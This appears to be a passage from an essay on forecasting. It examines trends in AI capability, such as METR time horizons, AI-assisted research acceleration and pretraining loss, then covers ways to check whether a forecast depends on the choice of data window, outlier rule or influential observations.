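One forecast from early 2026 was that growth would slow that year and return to a doubling every seven months in 2027. It was based on the view that reinforcement learning had temporarily boosted growth in 2024 and 2025. Reinforcement learning is a stage of training that rewards a model for correct solutions to problems such as coding tasks. AI companies had started with so little of it that they could increase it tenfold without needing much more total computing power. Once it used a large share of the total, it could grow only as fast as the total did.

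The slowdown had not appeared by November 2026. The new doubling time of 110 days is longer than January's 89 days for models since 2024, but it almost equals the 109 days from the original tasks, so the difference could easily come from the choice of tasks. It is too early to judge the prediction for 2027.

Another guess was too high. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a METR staff member guessed early in 2026 that horizons on METR's kind of software task would exceed 100 hours by the end of the year. The highest measurement in November was about a quarter of that, though the staff member had also expected METR to have trouble building tasks that could measure the true figure.

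Estimates of the recent pace have also changed quickly as new models came out. In August 2025, Ryan Greenblatt's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* put the doubling time at about 135 days for 2025 and 185 days for 2024. Five months later, METR estimated 109 days on the original tasks for models released since the start of 2024.

In *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI compared how well eight trend shapes predict AI progress on four measures, including METR's horizons. It fitted each shape to the data available at successive dates and scored its predictions, mainly for the following six months. On three of the four measures, the best predictions came from fitting one line to reasoning models and another to all other models. Reasoning models, which arrived in 2024, work through a problem at length before they answer, and companies train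 them with a lot of reinforcement learning. Their line started higher and rose two to three times as fast as the line for other models.

This result supports using data from after the change, and the split between periods has a known cause. But Epoch AI chose its candidates in 2026, when it already knew that reasoning models had done well. Several curves with steady acceleration also predicted well, so the test does not establish the growth rate. The fourth measure, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks with only five attempts each, showed no acceleration, but it had just one year of data from before reasoning models.

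### How reliable are the horizons?

METR's measurements could be wrong in ways that affect the time horizons but not their doubling time. For example, if every task takes people twice as long as METR estimates, the horizons would all double but still grow at the same rate.

ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, tested this on METR's data. METR treats the human time for each task as exactly known, although it often comes from a few successful attempts or an estimate. The reanalysis allowed for this uncertainty and for the attempts in which people failed. Doubling times changed by less than 10 percent in every variation, but counting failed attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47 percent. A consistent error as large as the typical difference between two people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If horizons double every 3.6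 months, that would shift the date at which models reach a given horizon by more than four months.

An error that grows with task length would change the slope. ErnestScribbler could not test whether stronger professionals had attempted the harder tasks. If they had, METR has underestimated how long those tasks would take an ordinary professional, and growth has been faster than it appears.

METR found that adding random errors to the human times had little effect. One of the original study's main authors argues that even errors related to task length would not matter much, because the longest tasks take about 10,000 times as long as the shortest. However, he passes on a colleague's warning that most long tasks have no human times, so METR may have misjudged how much growth accelerated in 2025. In the January set, people had completed only 5 of the 31 tasks estimated to take eight hours or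 more.

By a rough calculation, this problem matters more for recent trends. Suppose METR's estimates for the longest tasks are twice as high as they should be, so the newest horizons should be halved but the old ones are right. Correcting this removes one doubling from the record. There were about 12.6 doublings from early 2019 to November 2025, so the long-run doubling time would rise from 196 to about 213 days, or by 9 percent. There were about 7.8 doublings from the start of 2024, so the doubling time for that period would rise from 89 to about 102 days, or by 15 percent.

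Nguyen and Fithian examined a different assumption, that a task's difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of the time it takes a human. They fitted a flexible curve to METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 models and found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Their curve predicted success on held-out tasks better than METR's did. For models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, it also gave very different estimates from METR's, some of them outside METR's intervals.

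This problem doesn't seem to have seriously distorted the trends since 2023 and 2024, even though they start from models in that range. Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each model's ability directly, without converting it to human time. After rescaling, these abilities were almost identical to METR's published horizons. METR's straight-line assumption smooths over the flat stretch, so its trend seems to follow ability fairly well even where the horizons are inaccurate. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth, but they warn that tasks longer than today's could be unusually easy or hard for their length, which makes extrapolation beyond 30 hours less reliable.

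All these checks use well-defined tasks that a program can score. METR measured horizons for using a computer by sight that were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares METR's trend with OpenAI's data on work inside the company, using the length of tasks that models complete 80 percent of the time. Extending METR's trend to September 2026 gave almost 27 hours, while OpenAI's central estimate implies about 12 minutes. Naam also finds that OpenAI's figure grew far more slowly from June to October than such extrapolations predict. Four months is a short period, and OpenAI's tasks differ from METR's in many ways, but the gap is large enough that a trend from software benchmarks needs adjusting before it is used to forecast everyday research work.

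### When did Anthropic speed up?

In November 2026, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. The report used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks. METR estimated that the score had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026).

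The estimated change in slope depends on where the analyst puts the break and on whether the score may jump there. In *dprkay's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, dprkay (2026) redrew the chart with a jump when Anthropic introduced Mythos, a family of models larger than its earlier ones. The slope after the jump was only 1.63 times the earlier slope, or 1.69 times if the faster growth started ten weeks later to allow time for the new model to affect research. METR rejects the idea that there was only a jump, and dprkay agrees that the slope changed too.

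The two readings fit the same past data but give different forecasts. Suppose the score used to rise by 15 points a year. At 1.9 times that rate it rises by 28.5 points a year, and at 1.63 times by about 24.5. After two years the forecasts differ by about 8 points, or about half a year of progress at the old pace. The redrawn lines rest on few models, and dprkay lists noise as another possible explanation.

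Searching over possible dates for a break also tends to exaggerate the break, as with global temperature, unless the analyst corrects for the search. The public cannot fully check METR's choice because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR says much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

The cause of the change matters more for a forecast than its exact date. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reports METR's view that AI doing research is probably most of the reason why progress is still this fast. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. She estimates how much faster the research itself must have become:

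1. Progress comes from more computing power and from better methods. If only the methods improve faster, they must improve two to three times as fast to double overall progress.
2. Finding better methods takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, the rate of improvement grows with the square root of the work done, so the work must increase by a factor of 4 to 9.
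3. The easy improvements run out sooner when research is faster, so keeping up the pace takes still more. Her best guess is a factor of about 10.

Anthropic's staff informally reported about 12. If this is the cause, better models speed up the research that produces the next ones, and even a forecast based on the recent growth rate could be too low.

*nostalgebraist's Shortform* proposes a less dramatic cause for Anthropic's acceleration. OpenAI's pace of progress roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's did the same only in late 2025. Neither company sped up twice, so Anthropic's acceleration could be the same gain from reinforcement learning, arriving a year later. This also affects the choice of data, because a series of record-setting models switches between companies. The 2024 acceleration in that series was OpenAI's, so a forecaster who adds Anthropic's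 later one may count the same cause twice.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, takes a middle position. He accepts that AI has sped up research, but thinks part of the acceleration came from progress getting easier, for example through reinforcement learning. The public evidence is not enough to tell how much each cause contributed.

### A sharp break in pretraining loss

In November 2026, OpenAI published another series, which gives the pretraining loss of 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. Pretraining loss, or log-perplexity, measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of its training, so lower is better.

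In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), written for METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham fitted two lines to the loss, with a break between them. The best fit put the break in February 2026. The loss fell by 0.022 a year before the break and by 0.156 a year after it, 7.1 times as fast. The Swedish news site Techkoll reports that other ways of fitting the trend give a speed-up of 4 to 10 times (*METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten*, 2026).

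The ratio is so large partly because the earlier slope was so small. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and benefited from two years of research at once. If so, a forecast based on the earlier slope would underestimate progress, and one based on the later slope would overestimate it. The average over the whole record might be a better guide because it includes both the stall and the recovery. That average is a fall in loss of about 0.04 a year, if the record covers about three and a half years before the break and half a year after it.

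*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) published Anthropic's loss curve in December, and the curve gives this explanation some support. Techkoll reports that METR found Anthropic's loss also seemed to fall faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's. This may be partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling before 2026, while OpenAI's was nearly flat. The companies tested their models on different text, so the slopes themselves are not comparable.

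The general indexes of AI capability, including METR's own, show no break in early 2026. Three METR researchers suggest that models also differ in how well they use a longer answer to work through a problem, which the loss does not measure. Kaplan makes the related point that reinforcement learning greatly improved models' scores while leaving the loss almost unchanged. The loss therefore did not reflect most of the acceleration of 2024, and its own acceleration in 2026 may be weak evidence about time horizons.

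### Recent data or the long trend?

The best argument for using recent data is that companies have changed how they build AI. Reinforcement learning became a major part of training in 2024, and AI now does some of the research. A trend fitted to data since 2019 gives a lot of weight to models built before either change, which biases it towards slow growth. A forecaster who used that trend in January 2026 would have predicted 18 hours for November, but the measured figure, on harder tasks, was 50% higher.

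The argument for using the long trend is that a later start leaves few models to fit, so chance and the choice of tasks affect the estimate more. METR gave an interval of 107 to 161 days for the doubling time since 2023, but no interval for the doubling time since 2024. Recent growth may also include boosts that cannot last, such as the first large increase in reinforcement learning or OpenAI's recovery in pretraining. The long trend averages over earlier boosts and the slower periods between them.

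Models remain at a higher level after a boost ends. The table starts from a horizon of 27 hours on 20 November 2026 and shows when the horizon would reach 167 hours, about a month of full-time work.

| Growth from November 2026 | Horizon a year later | Date of a one-month horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling every 196 days | 98 hours | April 2028 |
| Doubling every 3.6 months for half a year, then every 196 days | 163 hours | November 2027 |
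| Doubling every 3.6 months | 272 hours | September 2027 |

In METR's original extrapolation from 2025, models would reach a one-month horizon in 2030. Growth has already been fast enough that they would reach it about two years earlier, even if growth returned to the old rate immediately.

For a forecast up to a year ahead, the recent rate seems the better central estimate, since the predicted slowdown has not happened and the causes of the fast growth are still present. The slow trend is a reasonable low estimate. Two years ahead, the forecasts from the two rates differ by a factor of almost 8, and the better choice depends mainly on whether AI's contribution to research keeps growing faster than the easy improvements run out.

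## How can a forecaster check that a result does not depend on these choices?

Forecasts for November 2026 made from METR's data ranged from 18 to 82 hours, depending only on which year the trend started. Anyone who reports one of these figures should know how much it would change under other reasonable choices. A forecaster can test the method on past dates, plot when it did well, run every reasonable combination of window and outlier rule, and rerun the forecast without the observations that affect it most.

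### Backtesting from successive dates

A backtest imitates the forecasts someone would have made in the past:

1. Pick a first forecast date that leaves enough earlier data to estimate from.
2. Apply the whole method, including its window and outlier rule, to the data available on that date, and forecast the next value.
3. Record the error, move forward one period and repeat.
4. Compare the average error with that of a simple benchmark, such as the average of all past values.

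Here are three methods applied to the last three years of the invented incident series, in which the counts were 16, 15 and 17.

| Data used | Forecast of 16 | Forecast of 15 | Forecast of 17 | Average miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All earlier years | 22.3 | 21.5 | 20.8 | 5.5 |
| All earlier years except the extreme one | 11.0 | 11.7 | 12.1 | 4.4 |
| Only the years after the extreme one | 14.0 | 15.0 | 15.0 | 1.3 |

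The last method does much better than the others in the backtest, because a backtest over calm years favors methods that ignore extremes. Its forecast for the eleventh year is 15.5. If the count is 90 again, that forecast misses by 74.5, while the average of all years misses by 69.6.

The ranking of forecasts also depends on how the forecaster scores the errors. Suppose ordinary years bring 15.5 incidents and extreme years bring 90. A forecast of 15.5 has a lower average absolute error than a forecast of 20.4 unless more than half of all years are extreme. Mean squared error gives large misses far more weight, so 20.4 scores better once the chance of an extreme year exceeds about 1 in 30. In choosing a score, forecasters are therefore also choosing how to treat outliers, often without noticing.

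A forecaster cannot use this record to test which treatment handles an extreme year better, even by starting the backtest earlier. All of these methods would have predicted 10.4 for the sixth year and missed by 79.6, because there was no earlier extreme year to keep or delete.

A forecaster can also easily let later information slip into step 2. Welch and Goyal (2007), in *A Comprehensive Look at The Empirical Performance of Equity Premium Prediction*, tested many variables that researchers had used to predict the equity premium, which is the return on shares minus the return on safe short-term debt. One variable measured whether people were consuming more or less than usual, given their wealth and income. Its inventors had estimated the usual level from the full record. In a backtest, this version had a typical error 1.61 percentage points a year lower than a forecast that used the average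 of past premiums. When Welch and Goyal estimated the usual level from only the data available at each date, the typical error was 0.14 points higher than that of the same average.

Revised statistics cause the same problem, so a fair backtest uses the numbers forecasters had at the time. Rossi points out that a researcher who looks up economic output for December 2000 a year later may find that the number has changed.

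### Plotting relative accuracy over time

A method can have a good average score even if it did well in only one period. Welch and Goyal therefore plotted a running total for each predictor. For each year, they added the benchmark's squared error and subtracted the predictor's, so the line rises in years when the predictor was more accurate and falls when it was less accurate. If the line is higher at the end of a period than at the start, the predictor was more accurate than the benchmark over that period. A reader can use the chart to compare different start and end dates for the scoring.

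For many predictors, much of the improvement in forecasts came from the oil shock of 1973 to 1975. American share prices fell by 41 percent between October 1973 and September 1974, then recovered most of the loss by June 1975. The ratio of dividends to share prices forecast best from 1937 to 1984, and more than half of its gain in that period came from the oil shock. Without hindsight, only one predictor made significantly better yearly forecasts than the benchmark, and that was new shares as a proportion of all the shares and debt that companies issued. It too did especially well during the oil shock, but over the 30 years to 2005 its squared errors were roughly a tenth larger than the benchmark's.

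Two groups of researchers had disagreed about whether that predictor worked. According to Welch and Goyal, whether it looks significant can depend on small changes in the final year of the data.

The result can also depend on when the data and the forecasts begin. Welch and Goyal scored each predictor by how much it reduced squared errors, with a small penalty for the parameters it needed. The ratio of company earnings to share prices scored −1.8 percent with data from 1872 and forecasts from 1892. It scored 3.4 percent with data from 1927 and forecasts from 1947, but −3.2 percent if the forecasts began in 1965.

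Forecasters can disagree about how much credit a predictor deserves for doing well during one shock. The oil shock years were consecutive and unusual, so success in them is much weaker evidence than success in the same number of separate years. But good forecasts are especially valuable in a crash, and nobody knows in advance which years will be unusual. Welch and Goyal give both arguments, but put more weight on the fact that no predictor of yearly returns had done well in the 30 years after the oil shock.

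Welch and Goyal found a possible exception in forecasts five years ahead. A predictor based on companies' investment did well in the last three decades, but mainly because it anticipated the crash that began in 2000. In 1997 it predicted a slightly negative premium for 1998–2002. The benchmark forecast was about 31 percent, and the actual premium was about −23 percent. They hesitated to endorse the predictor because they had so few separate five-year periods.

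Goyal, Welch and Zafirov (2024) repeated the exercise in *A Comprehensive 2022 Look at the Empirical Performance of Equity Premium Prediction*, using data to the end of 2021 and adding 29 predictors from more recent papers. More than a third of the new predictors no longer had a significant relation with the premium, even in the data used to fit them. Half of the rest forecast poorly. So at most about a third passed both tests, even though the data included the periods researchers had used to discover them. An earlier version, *A Comprehensive Look at the Empirical Performance of Equity Premium Prediction II* (Welch, Goyal and Zafirov), also compared the two halves of each record. A reliable predictor should have a similar effect in both halves, and the effect should certainly not change sign.

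A rise on such a chart may be chance, and the fluctuation test checks for this. It comes from Giacomini and Rossi's *Forecast comparisons in unstable environments* (2010) and has three steps:

1. At each forecast date, subtract one method's squared error from the other's.
2. Average these differences over a rolling window of dates, and divide the average by its standard error.
3. Move the window through the record, and compare the largest result with a threshold that allows for the search over dates.

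Rossi applied the fluctuation test to two methods of forecasting the exchange rate between the pound and the dollar, using monthly data from 1973. One method predicted no change, and the other used the difference between British and American interest rates. Their mean squared errors were almost equal, at 0.0245 and 0.0249, and ordinary tests found no significant difference. The fluctuation test showed that the interest-rate method had been significantly better in the mid-1980s, but not afterwards.

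A similar test detects bias that cancels out over time. The Federal Reserve's inflation forecasts were too low in the 1970s and too high later. A standard test showed no sign of bias, with a p-value of 0.81, because the errors averaged about zero. When Rossi repeated the test in rolling windows, it clearly rejected the hypothesis that the forecasts were unbiased.

*Testing for Equal Average Forecast Accuracy in Possibly Unstable Environments* (Harvey, Leybourne and Zu) shows that the standard test of equal accuracy can also miss a real difference in average accuracy between two methods if the gap in their accuracy varies over time.

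But the fluctuation test also requires a choice of window. Fabian Krueger's software for the test accepts windows of between 10 and 90 percent of the forecasts. Rossi centres each window on its date, so a window of 30 percent gives no result for the last 15 percent of dates, which matter most to someone choosing a method today.

### Running every reasonable combination

A forecaster can also calculate the result for every reasonable combination of choices, which researchers call a multiverse analysis. Plotting the results from smallest to largest gives a specification curve, and marks below each result usually show which choices produced it. The table shows the results for the eleventh year of the invented series, using each combination of eight windows and three treatments of the extreme year.

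| Window | Mean | Mean without the 90 | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last 3 years | 16.0 | 16.0 | 16.0 |
| Last 4 years | 15.5 | 15.5 | 15.5 |
| Last 5 years | 30.4 | 15.5 | 16.0 |
| Last 6 years | 27.0 | 14.4 | 15.5 |
| Last 7 years | 24.7 | 13.8 | 15.0 |
| Last 8 years | 22.8 | 13.1 | 14.5 |
| Last 9 years | 21.6 | 13.0 | 14.0 |
| All 10 years | 20.4 | 12.7 | 13.0 |

Eighteen of the 24 forecasts lie between 12.7 and 16, and the other six lie between 20.4 and 30.4. The six high forecasts are the means that include the extreme year, and that year again matters more than the length of the window.

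The low forecasts outnumber the high ones three to one because of the methods chosen, so their number does not make them more likely to be right. Two of the three treatments reduce the influence of the extreme year, and the two shortest windows leave it out. Adding a fourth treatment that caps the 90 would produce eight more low forecasts without adding any evidence.

In their yearly tests, Welch and Goyal tried 16 single predictors, mostly with two starting dates for the forecasts, which gives 31 backtests. In 26 of them, the predictor had a larger typical error than the average of past premiums. In the other five, it reduced the error by at most 0.3 percentage points, while the premium typically varied by about 18 points from year to year. One unlucky choice of period would not easily explain such a consistent result.

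The usual objection is that unreasonable combinations dilute the result. An investor with a good theoretical reason to trust one predictor could argue that the failure of 15 others is no evidence against it. Someone who dislikes a finding could also obscure it by adding dozens of badly designed variations.

The objection is a good reason to choose the combinations carefully, but not to report only one. Which combinations are reasonable depends on the purpose of the forecast. The suitable forecasts run from 12.7 to 16 for an ordinary year, and from 20.4 to 30.4 for a budget that must cover extreme years. Much of the disagreement in the full table comes from mixing forecasts for these two purposes.

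### Searching for the best window

Running many combinations becomes misleading if the forecaster reports only the best one. Suppose two methods are equally accurate in the long run, and an analyst compares them over the last tenth of the record, the last two tenths, and so on up to the full record. Each comparison has a 5 percent chance of showing a significant difference by luck. The chance that at least one of the ten shows one is about 19 percent, if the differences in the methods' squared errors are independent and roughly normal. The chance would be 40 percent if the ten periods did not overlap.

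A backtest does not automatically prevent selective reporting, because an analyst can run backtests with many windows and publish only the one that worked. Rossi notes that even tests on data the model has not seen can be selected in this way.

Welch and Goyal tested a procedure that each year considered every combination of predictors and used the one with the smallest forecast errors so far. Its typical error was 1.69 percentage points larger than the benchmark's, and larger than that of almost any single predictor. With so many combinations to choose from, the best record was often due to luck or to conditions that had ended.

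Choosing the window before looking at the results prevents a forecaster from searching for one that gives a preferred answer. The best reasons for choosing a window come from outside the series. Welch and Goyal set three rules for their periods and reported the results for each. One rule started the forecasts 20 years into the data, another started them no earlier than 1965, and the third excluded all data from before 1927.

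A window fixed in advance can still be a bad one. Fixing it also gives less protection against choosing a window to suit the result when the history is well known. For example, anyone choosing a start date for terrorism deaths already knows when 9/11 happened. An analyst with no outside reason to choose a particular date can compare windows on the earlier part of the record, then test the best one once on the rest. Another option is to average forecasts from several windows, which avoids having to choose one.

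### Dropping the most influential observations

The fourth check asks how few observations someone would have to remove to reverse a result. Trying every possible set takes too long. With 400 observations there are more than a billion ways to remove four, and at one second each the calculations would take over 33 years. Broderick, Giordano and Meager (2020), in *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric*, use a shortcut:

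1. Calculate how much the estimate would change if one observation had slightly less weight, and use this to approximate the effect of removing it. Do this for every observation.
2. Sort the observations by effect, and add up the largest effects in the desired direction until the total would reverse the result.
3. Remove those observations and run the analysis again to confirm it.

Removing an observation changes an average by roughly the observation's distance from the average divided by the number of observations. In the invented series, removing the 90 should lower the average by (90 − 20.4)/10, or about 7. It actually falls by 7.7, from 20.4 to 12.7. The shortcut is accurate when the removed observations are a small share of the data, and step 3 catches most mistakes.

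Broderick and colleagues applied the method to seven randomized trials of microcredit, which gave some households or communities better access to small loans. The largest trial, in Mexico, covered 16,561 households. Access to loans appeared to lower household profits by $4.55 every two weeks, with a standard error of 5.88. Removing one household changed the estimate to a gain of $0.40, and removing 15 changed it to a gain of $7.03 with a standard error of 2.55, which is statistically significant.

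The change of sign is not surprising, since the original estimate was less than one standard error from zero. The significant gain is more worrying, because a reader would normally take it as good evidence that the loans worked.

Statistically significant results can be fragile too. In an experiment in Oregon that gave poor adults the chance to enrol in public health insurance, most measures of health improved significantly, but removing about half a percent of the people could often reverse the direction of the effect. In a study of cash payments to poor Mexican households, by contrast, changing the sign of the last estimate required removing 697 observations, or 6.6 percent.

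Broderick and colleagues argue that a result is fragile mainly because the effect is small compared with the noise, which can happen even in normally distributed data. They are answering the objection that heavy-tailed data, such as household profits, will always look fragile. Their formulas imply that removing the most influential 1 percent of 16,561 normally distributed observations moves an estimate by about 3.4 standard errors. Many significant results from large samples would no longer be significant after a shift that large.

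But the objection holds for very small sets. Removing the 15 most influential households from the Mexican trial moved the estimate by 2 standard errors. If profits had been normally distributed, it would have moved by about 0.4.

A result can still depend on a few observations after large values have been removed. In the cash payment study, the researchers had already excluded households with very high consumption. The estimated benefit for neighbours who were not poor was still no longer statistically significant once Broderick and colleagues removed three more observations.

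*Testing Most Influential Sets* (Konrad and Kuschnig, 2025) proposes a test of whether a few observations have more influence than would be expected by chance. The test sets the suspicious observations aside, divides the rest into blocks, and finds the greatest influence within each block. It uses these values to estimate how large the greatest influence in the full data would normally be. If the data have heavy tails, the test allows for much greater influence.

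Whether a set of observations has excessive influence under the test depends on more than how much the estimate changes without them. In a dataset of 20,800 law students, removing 77 observations reversed the sign of one estimate, but their influence was not excessive. Removing a different set of 17 only halved the same estimate, yet their influence was excessive. Among 1,295 sparrows, leaving out one bird raised the estimated slope between two body measurements from 0.011 to 0.219. This was far more than chance would explain, and someone had probably entered the bird's two measurements in the wrong order.

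The test works only for linear regression, and it needs enough data to fill the blocks, so it could not help with a ten-year record that contains one extreme year. An observation's influence can also be normal for heavy-tailed data and still determine the forecast, as 9/11 does for average terrorism deaths.

Broderick and colleagues suggest treating fragile results as less likely to hold in populations that differ somewhat from the one studied, rather than discarding them. Forecasters nearly always face this problem, because the future differs somewhat from the past. In a time series, it makes sense to remove whole episodes as well as single observations, since leaving out only 1974 would keep much of the oil shock in the data.

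### What agreement cannot rule out

All four checks use the same past data. Every window in the table above contains the last three years, so if the agency had started missing half of all incidents in those years, the error would affect all 24 forecasts. Because the windows overlap, agreement between them is weaker evidence than agreement between the same number of windows that shared no data.

Forecasts can agree across every period and outlier rule and still miss a kind of change that isn't in the past data. If a series has always stayed at 10, every choice gives a forecast of 10, however far the level is about to move.

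Welch and Goyal report that, until the oil shock, the ratio of companies' book value to their market value was an excellent predictor of the equity premium, both in the data used to fit it and in backtests. An investor who checked it in the early 1970s would have had good reason to trust it. But over the 30 years to 2005, its squared errors were about a quarter larger than those of the simple average.
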